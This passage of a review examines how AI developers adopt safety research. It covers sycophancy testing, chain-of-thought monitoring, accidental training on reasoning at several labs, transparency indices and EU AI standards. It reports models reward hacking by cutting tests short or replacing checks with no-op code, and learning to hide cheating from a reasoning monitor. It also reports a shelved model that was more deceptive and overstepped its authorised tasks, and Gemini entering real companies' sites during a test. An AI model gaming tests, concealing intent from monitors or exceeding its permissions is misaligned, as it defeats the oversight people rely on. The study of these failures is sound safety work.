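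OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that guidance into a release test. OpenAI also admitted that its research on issues such as mirroring and emotional reliance had not "yet become part of the deployment process". Although those issues are related to sycophancy rather than the same problem, the gap between research and release was the same.

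### Behaviour problems as a reason to block a release

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

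OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included results from a sycophancy test. It came two years and eight months after Perez's paper but only about three months after the failed update, which suggests that the test was not especially hard to build once the company wanted one.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

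This is consistent with OpenAI keeping its 2025 promise, which covered deception. But nearly 17 months had passed, and OpenAI might have held back a deceptive model anyway. To tell whether the promise led to the decision, an outsider would need to know which rule the reviewers applied and when the company wrote it.

### Why penalising bad thoughts can backfire

The other case begins with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes an advanced model that OpenAI trained to write code that passed automatic tests. The model found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or trigger a signal that made the testing software skip them.

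The researchers monitored the model with GPT-4o, which is weaker at programming. Given only the model's actions and final output, GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks. Given the chain of thought as well, it caught 95%, because the intention to cheat was often explicit there, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers could calculate these shares because both tricks left text in the code that a simple search could find, but nobody knows what share of subtler hacks the monitor would catch.

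An obvious next step is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this in March 2025 experiments with a less advanced model. The model could edit the tests, but they told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals.

Without a penalty, the model cheated steadily more during training, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought eventually caught nearly all of the cheating. With the penalty, the model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one case, the model's reasoning looked like ordinary debugging, but the model then replaced the failing check with a line of code that did nothing.

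The penalty had this effect because the model earned its reward by passing the tests without alerting the monitor. It could do this by solving the problem honestly or by cheating without writing about it, and it learned to do some of both.

The harm was also slow to appear. Early in training, the penalty produced more honest solutions and no extra cheating. Baker and colleagues could see when this changed only because they had designed tasks that made cheating easy to count. A developer using ordinary tasks would see the suspicious reasoning disappear and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

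They also tried training a model without penalising its reasoning, then using the monitor afterwards to reject suspicious solutions. The model could make up to 32 attempts at each task. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose quickly among the accepted solutions of the penalised model but stayed low for the unpenalised one. The drawback was that, midway through training, the unpenalised model often used all 32 attempts without producing a solution the monitor accepted.

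OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) drew on these results to strongly recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. A company that does not want customers to see raw reasoning can show them a summary written by another model. The evidence came from one kind of task, and the monitor in the penalty experiment could not see the model's actions, which made cheating easier to hide. Still, a developer loses little by following the advice if the alternative is a model that cheats without showing it in its chain of thought.

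### The July 2025 paper

Four months later, 41 researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can reveal its plans. On hard tasks, the model has to use the chain of thought as working memory. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning from habit, though training can change this habit more easily than the need for working memory on hard tasks.

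They list several ways this access could be lost. A developer might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Training only the final answers to look good can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New designs might let models do more of their reasoning without words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use such a technique, called recurrent depth. A company could therefore follow the rule about rewards and still end up with reasoning that nobody can read.

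Korbak and colleagues made cautious recommendations. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. They warned against unconditional commitments because some training on reasoning might make models safer. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything. The rule that companies later broke was internal, and outsiders know about it mainly because companies described the breaches as mistakes.

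### Breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In most of these incidents, the program or model that set the reward could read the chain of thought when it was not supposed to. This gave the model being trained a possible incentive to hide things, though it does not prove that the reasoning changed the reward.

| Company | Models | Extent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | Unclear priorities |
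| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview; also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview | A separate technical error |
| OpenAI | Several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Accidental grading of reasoning |
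| Google | A small training run, not part of any production model | Not stated | Penalty applied to reasoning by accident |

The Anthropic cases come from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Redwood drew on Anthropic's own system cards and risk reports, and its main complaint was that Anthropic had made this kind of mistake more than once. Redwood argued that after the first technical error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that nothing similar could happen again, but a separate error went unnoticed through the training of three models.

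Redwood Research did not think the incidents were typical of Anthropic's safety work, since Anthropic was not relying much on chains of thought to argue that its models were safe. It was more worried about later models. As companies hand more of their development to AI systems, fewer people will check the details, and the same kind of mistake could mislead a company about a dangerous model.

OpenAI disclosed its own breaches in May 2026, after scanning past training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect training on chains of thought. To check for damage, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and their scores were similar. It also measured how easily a monitor can read the model's intentions, which stayed roughly constant during the affected training. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the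 error and got a similar result.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its investigation and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees that the damage was probably small, and says the investigation removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have added. The evidence rules out a large effect, but both checks could have missed a small and specific one. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide a 1% effect caused by seeing the reasoning.

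Redwood Research gives an example of what the checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded attempts and lost reward only for those. Since the graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of all attempts, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million (Redwood's article gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). In a very large training run, that might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes, while the rest of its reasoning stayed readable. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at about 3%. OpenAI staff thought the example unlikely but could not share their reasons, and the size of the training run is a commercial secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

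Google's case is the clearest sign of harm. The company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes this mistake and uses it to explain why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Dragan had also co-written the July 2025 paper. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

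During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate as those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1).

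For comparison, Google had a similar run from after it stopped the reward system from seeing the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is only one pair of runs, but it matches what Baker and colleagues had found in a deliberate experiment a year and a half earlier. It also suggests that OpenAI's reassuring results don't show that accidental exposure is harmless in general.

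### What prevention would have cost

Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger Anthropic error in a few hours while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were being trained. It also estimates that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to build a process that catches most such errors before training. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward system received. If a share p of all examples contains reasoning that should not be there, the chance that a random sample of n examples includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

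| Share of examples affected | Chance of finding one in 100 | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Reading a small sample would almost certainly have caught the 8% error, if the reader knew what to look for and the sample covered every kind of training task. According to an Anthropic passage quoted in the comments on Redwood's article, the error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a few science and engineering problems. A reader who sampled only programming tasks would have missed it.

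Rare errors need an automatic test. Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward system can see the reasoning. A computer can repeat this check thousands of times.

Redwood Research calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, and the estimate of a couple of weeks was made in hindsight. That is little time to spend preventing one known mistake, but a company that tried to prevent every mistake of similar importance would need many such checks and would have to guess in advance which ones mattered. This excuse is weaker for Anthropic's later error, because the company had already made a similar one.

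### Three different failures

The cases went wrong at different points, so they need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had codified the finding | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025 | Write a test and decide what result blocks a release |
| The rule was unclear | Anthropic staff lacked clear priorities on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 | State whether rewards may depend on reasoning, and who can allow exceptions |
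| Staff did not carry out a clear rule | Technical errors exposed reasoning in later Anthropic and OpenAI models | Check training automatically and put someone in charge |

These categories overlap a little. OpenAI had included its position on sycophancy in the goals for its models, but had not made it a condition of release. Redwood's explanation of the Opus 4 case is also tentative, and without the company's internal messages it is hard to tell whether a rule was unclear or missing.

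The distinction is useful because a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless for another. Another paper on hidden reasoning would not have fixed Anthropic's technical errors, since the company already knew the rule. OpenAI's automatic scan would not have stopped the flattering update, because the scan checks for something else. Cabana and colleagues made the same point about doctors and clinical guidelines.

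A technical error that breaks a clear rule is a failure of fidelity, and so is recording an unfinished checklist as complete, as the Ontario surgical teams did. Unlike those teams, the AI staff probably thought they were following the rule, so reminding them of it would have done little good. A study that measured translation lags only up to adoption would have counted the chain-of-thought rule as a quick success and missed the later breaches.

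### What voluntary reports leave out

A good incident report can establish that a failure happened and at which step. It can also show that a company made much the same mistake twice, which is hard to learn any other way. But it can't show how common such failures are, because nobody publishes a count of the occasions on which they could have occurred. OpenAI mentioned five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and withdrew one version for sycophancy, but we can't calculate a failure rate from this because other updates may have had faults that nobody noticed.

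Companies also decide what counts as an incident. In May 2026, during a security test, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises press reports. Google said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the exercise and stopped each time, so the company did not consider the episode an example of misalignment. That may be a fair description, but other developers and the public could not judge it until Google disclosed the episode.

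Comparing companies by their reports is especially risky, because the company that looks hardest for problems and discloses the most can appear the worst. When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of the reward system. Soon afterwards OpenAI disclosed that it had not kept them out, which had gone unreported only because nobody had yet looked in the right way.

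Sometimes the right test does not exist when a developer releases a model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which could help a model mislead a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the skill came later.

Voluntary reports also miss many cases of harm in hospitals. David Classen and colleagues (2011) examined 795 patient records from three American hospitals and found 393 cases in which care had harmed a patient. The hospitals' voluntary reporting had caught four of them. A structured review of the records, in which trained staff looked for warning signs such as the use of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery, found 354.

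AI developers could do something similar by checking a random sample of training runs and releases, then publishing how many they checked and how many problems they found. OpenAI's scan of its past training is a start. If the company also published how many runs the scan covered and how often it missed errors planted as a test, outsiders could estimate how common this mistake is at OpenAI.

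## Interviews, surveys and document audits of AI companies

AI developers rarely publish checks of their own training runs, so outsiders mostly learn about company practice by asking staff or by reading what companies release. Interviews, surveys and document audits cover more companies than incident reports do. But staff may describe their work too favourably, and a document shows what a company promised or chose to disclose, which may differ from what it did.

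### What staff report

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built benchmarks for safety problems such as toxic language, bias and harm to mental health. Four worked in industry and one at a university. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

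The developers often could not tell whether anyone was using their tests. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other companies had adopted it. That developer had planned to keep improving the benchmark but lost the incentive. Only one of the five developers made regular updates.

Safety benchmarks need updating because publishing them can make them less reliable. Companies collect training data from the web, so a new model may already have been trained on the questions. The developer who made regular updates estimated an expiry date for each set of questions. Medical guidelines also go out of date, but publishing one does not make it less accurate.

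Industry participants did not use published benchmarks to assess their own companies' systems. They relied on internal tests that drew on user feedback, records of real use and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A company could therefore borrow an idea from a public benchmark without running it, and outsiders would not know. In some cases, choosing not to use a published benchmark may also be good judgement. One participant had often found published safety benchmarks "quite lacking", and another said that even psychiatric clinicians struggled to agree on which answers were harmful.

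Li and colleagues had only five participants, recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, so their study cannot show how common any of this is. A much larger literature covers "responsible AI", a broader field that includes fairness, privacy and accessibility as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies from this literature. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, with an average of 201.

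The reviewers found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, companies had made the work more routine, and more of them used toolkits and guidelines. But staff often lacked training, and their organisations supported them unevenly. The tools were also poorly suited to particular products, industries and stages of development. For example, a toolkit for checking a hiring program may be little help to a team training a chatbot.

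All nine reviewers had published studies that qualified for the review, and five work at Microsoft, so they know the field well but are not neutral observers. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, which leaves Chinese developers largely uncovered. The biggest weakness is that just two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, whereas for audit and feedback alone, medicine has hundreds of randomised trials. Researchers can list the barriers in AI companies, as Cabana and colleagues did for doctors in 1999, but they have hardly begun to test what removes them.

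### What companies study and disclose

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which problems researchers choose to study. The team collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release.

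A separate keyword search found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas of deployment, such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and legal liability. The team's summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (AI Disclosures Project, 2025), concludes that 96% of the companies' safety output stops before deployment. That does not follow, because a paper on none of these topics could still be about systems in use. The count also leaves out unpublished research and system cards, where companies report many of their tests.

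Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies neglect deployment because they have little to gain from publicising harm by their own products. Universities have no such motive, yet their share was only two percentage points higher. Academics may have lacked data, since companies hold the records of how people use their models. If so, commercial secrecy could help explain both figures.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, measured disclosure directly by scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 covered the data, computing power and other resources behind a company's main model, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use after release. Companies could respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

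Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Since most scores were zero, they would have agreed on more than half of the indicators by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was roughly 0.75 out of 1, close to what Yao's two reviewers achieved when they judged heart guidelines.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of the fall may come from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the team deliberately made some of the others stricter. Also, only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Still, some companies did disclose less. For example, in 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

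IBM scored 95 in the index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members included, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much a good result is due to the model having seen the questions before.

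### Published policy and observed conduct

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, though progress is uneven and slower than deployment. A company can earn a point on the transparency index for publishing a whistleblower policy even if it punishes whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess how companies act as well as what they publish.

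The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

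The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
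| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The experts found several gaps between policy and conduct. Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy, but it had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. OpenAI had strong external testing, but it told the institute that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so OpenAI may look worse only because it shared this information.

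Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped published pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some of the new conditions for pausing depend on what competitors do. A study of publication dates alone would miss these changes. Doctors abandon a practice when better evidence contradicts its use, whereas a condition about competitors has nothing to do with whether pausing would reduce risk.

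The grades are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how closely the experts agreed. It also cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. DeepSeek received an F for risk assessment, although it has reportedly run tests for dangerous capabilities without publishing them. One of the 37 indicators rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company could test its models well and still fail both.

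### Could existing methods have prevented recent incidents?

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The organisers based a draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and other research agendas, and revised it after several rounds of comments. The final statement, published in July, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use these methods.

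If this is right, slow adoption is doing more harm than missing research in those cases. But the statement gives no count of incidents and no method for deciding which were preventable. The organisers describe rounds of comments, with no systematic search, vote or rating of certainty. The agreement of so many specialists, some from the companies concerned, deserves weight, but a heart society would have labelled it level C. The statement is also not fully independent of the safety index, since Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj graded companies for the index and sat on the Singapore steering committee.

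The statement supports the claim most concretely in the case of sexual images of children and fake nude pictures of real people. It describes the science in this area as fairly mature and lists adoption and common standards among the main obstacles. Some commercial services still lack effective safeguards. OpenAI's sycophantic update also fits the claim, because researchers had published a suitable test more than two years earlier.

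Other problems still need research, and faster adoption alone would not solve them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, and current safeguards on such models are fairly easy to remove. Some models recognise when they are being tested, which has undermined some existing evaluations.

Researchers could test the claim by taking a random sample of incidents and asking independent reviewers whether a method available beforehand would have prevented each one. To limit hindsight bias, the reviewers would also need to estimate what the method would have cost and how many other precautions seemed equally urgent at the time.

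### Pressure and inconvenience

One explanation for slow adoption is that a company uses a safety technique only when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure can come from the company's leaders, employees, customers or governments. Besides costing money, a technique may need unfamiliar software, add steps to a process, or require skills the company lacks, such as managing large groups of human raters.

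On this account, a technique can fail to spread for three reasons. The company may hardly care, it may care but find the technique too much trouble, or the technique may make the product so much worse or more expensive that the company won't adopt it even under strong pressure. Researchers can help most with the second problem by making a technique easier to use, as Anthropic did when it cut the computing demands of its classifiers.

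Several cases fit the idea that adoption depends on convenience and pressure. Training on human feedback improved the product, so companies needed little pressure to keep using it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process only after one of its updates flattered users, when the pressure had increased. The weakened pledges also fit, since pausing while competitors continue is very inconvenient. The responsible-AI review found uneven organisational support, which looks like low pressure, and poorly fitting tools, which are inconvenient.

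Other findings fit less well. The benchmark developers in industry had reasons to doubt that published tests were informative, which is different from finding them inconvenient. Lack of training is a separate obstacle, because staff cannot apply a method they do not understand, however strong the pressure. Anthropic repeatedly exposed reasoning to its reward systems, which is even harder to explain because the company already had a rule against this and could apparently have prevented it with little effort.

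The explanation is also hard to refute, because nobody has measured pressure or inconvenience. IBM's high transparency score could reflect demands from its business customers or a choice by its leaders, and both would count as pressure. If researchers infer pressure from whether a company adopted a finding, no result could contradict the explanation. To test it, they would have to estimate pressure and inconvenience for a list of unused findings, and then see which ones companies adopt.

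*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account in which nobody has to weigh pros and cons. Staff depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal. For example, engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Commercial pressure contributes, as do past success, weak outside oversight and a division of labour that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.

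The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the problem is incentives, regulators or customers can put more pressure on companies to adopt safety practices, and researchers can make those practices more convenient. If the problem is gradual drift, the company needs safety staff who do not report to the managers responsible for the release, and a rule that someone must answer the safety staff's objections in writing.

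The AI Disclosures Project blames OpenAI's sycophantic update on competition for market share, but reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw it as an honest technical mistake. Both explanations fit the account by Barkett and colleagues, in which pressure sets the schedule while staff sincerely believe the product is safe. But they built their argument on the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they acknowledge that such well-known cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Their evidence on AI companies comes from public sources, such as statements by departing staff, and not from observation inside the companies.

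### The same barriers in hospitals

Most of the barriers that Cabana and colleagues found among doctors have a counterpart in AI companies.

| Barrier among doctors | Closest finding in AI companies | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing about a guideline | Awareness of responsible AI has grown, but training is limited | Which staff know about a particular safety finding |
| Disagreeing with it or doubting that it helps | Some benchmark developers distrust published safety benchmarks | How well companies' internal tests work |
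| Doubting one's ability to carry it out | Staff often lack expertise | How well staff carry out safety procedures |
| Habit | Gradual drift, argued mainly from disasters in other industries | Internal objections and exceptions to rules |
| Lack of time, money or support | Uneven organisational support and poorly fitting tools | Safety budgets, staffing and release schedules |

The match is loose because the doctors were asked to follow advice written by others, while a frontier developer often writes its own rules and can change them. Many of the responsible-AI studies also concern ordinary businesses that use AI, whose staff may face different problems from those at the few companies that build the most advanced models.

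Access to companies is a bigger obstacle to comparison. Nearly all of England's intensive-care units supplied infection data for Matching Michigan, and some let researchers watch staff at work. But when Wan and colleagues asked 23 AI companies for transparency reports, they received only seven, and Li and colleagues struggled to recruit even a handful of industry staff. The companies that respond may be those with the best practices to report, so the barriers could be greater than these studies suggest.

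Outsiders therefore learn what AI companies do from the companies' own reports, much as the Ontario government learned about surgical checklist use from the reports its hospitals submitted. Li and colleagues propose that a body such as NIST, the US standards agency, collect information on which benchmarks companies use and share it with the benchmarks' developers. That would give developers a basic measure of uptake without requiring companies to publish their internal tests.

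## Records of standards bodies and legislators

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to study its internal procedures, but the dates of standards and laws are public. In Europe, nearly three years and five months passed between the first official request for AI standards and the day one of them gained legal effect. California's legislature and the drafters of the EU's code of practice each finished in less than ten months, partly because they left more of the detail to companies.

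### How a European standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery.

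Making a harmonised standard normally takes six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. For AI, it went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. A committee drafts the text. Experts join through their national bodies, and Commission officials attend as observers.
3. CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, usually for 12 weeks. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote on the draft.
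4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text, usually over eight weeks. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and the law.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

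A company can follow a standard before citation, but it gets no legal protection from doing so.

The Commission assesses standards against a checklist. Among other things, a standard should be clear, match the law and contain tests that others can reproduce. A medical guideline panel would also ask how certain the evidence is that a measure prevents harm, but none of the criteria the Commission described to the Ombudsman covers this.

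### EN 18286 from committee to citation

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the process for the AI Act. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies providing high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. It therefore covers how a company organises its work rather than which safety techniques the company should use.

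| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC set up the AI committee, JTC 21 | June 2021 | |
| Commission's first request | 22 May 2023 | About 23 months |
| Amended request | June 2025 | About 25 months |
| Governing boards agree on shortcuts | 14–16 October 2025 | About 4 months |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 2 weeks |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 255 days |
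| Legal effect after citation | 14 October 2026 | 94 days |

Most of these dates come from the institutions involved. The European Commission gives the date for the committee, and the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* gives the date of the first request. The date the enquiry opened comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and is consistent with an announcement by CEN and CENELEC that the enquiry would start within weeks. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives the exact days of adoption and legal effect, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline confirms the month of legal effect.

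The process took 1,241 days from the first request to legal effect. Drafting up to the public enquiry took 892 of those days, or 72%. The committee missed its April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

The committee started work on the request before the AI Act was final, so its experts were drafting while Parliament and the member states were still changing the law considerably. The Act was published in July 2024, and EN 18286 took two years and three months from then.

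The committee's size also slowed it down. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest anyone in the field has seen. The committee also could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as it stood, because the Commission found that its idea of risk and its purpose differed from those of Article 17.

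In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, structure and the level of detail in their requirements. According to Smith, a deeper problem was that the Commission wanted standards in areas where no state of the art existed yet. Committees cannot solve this by agreeing on wording, because the research is missing.

Other fields have similar delays. Smith notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

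### How late standards helped to postpone the law

The main duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without cited standards, companies would have had to show compliance in other ways, which Smith expects to be more complex and expensive.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed compliance deadlines for AI systems. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original deadlines.

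The preamble lists late standards as one reason for the change, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. There was also political pressure to reduce burdens on business, so nobody can say how much of the postponement the late standards caused. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

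But the timing supports the official explanation. EN 18286 gained legal effect ten weeks after the original date, and it covers only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. Standards for the other nine were still being developed in October 2026.

Changing the law turned out to be much faster than writing the standard. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the regulation carries the date 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. (The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May for its adoption, so even official summaries need checking against the legal text.)

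Postponing the duties will exempt more systems from them, because a system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The delay may also reward companies that benefit from late standards and have staff on the committee, though this doesn't show that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

### The dispute over speed and consensus

In October 2025, the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the result of a public enquiry was positive, the national bodies could skip the formal vote, and the committee would leave comments from the enquiry until the next version.

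CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the acceleration as a temporary answer to an urgent need. The working groups would still see each draft and comment on it, and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. The committee would begin preparing the next version immediately after publication.

Smith reports that the committee's experts argued heatedly over working methods, participation rules and governance. In Smith's account, people were torn between helping companies meet the legal deadline and making sure the standards were technically sound and had broad support.

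Both shortcuts are risky. A small drafting group favours experts whose employers can pay for their time. Leaving comments for the next version is riskier, because the first version can protect companies legally while it still contains a known fault. A medical panel would face the same criticism if it published a recommendation and promised to deal with serious objections later.

The two measures also differ in how much time they can save. A formal vote normally takes eight weeks, less than 5% of the 1,241 days that EN 18286 needed, though preparing a text for the vote adds more time. Drafting was the main delay, so the small group could probably save more time. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of EN 18286 does not mention whether it went to a formal vote, so its dates can't be used to judge how well skipping the vote worked.

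Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, was more concerned about who was writing the standards. It found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society (Euronews, 2025). But according to the Commission, the committee's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025, showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

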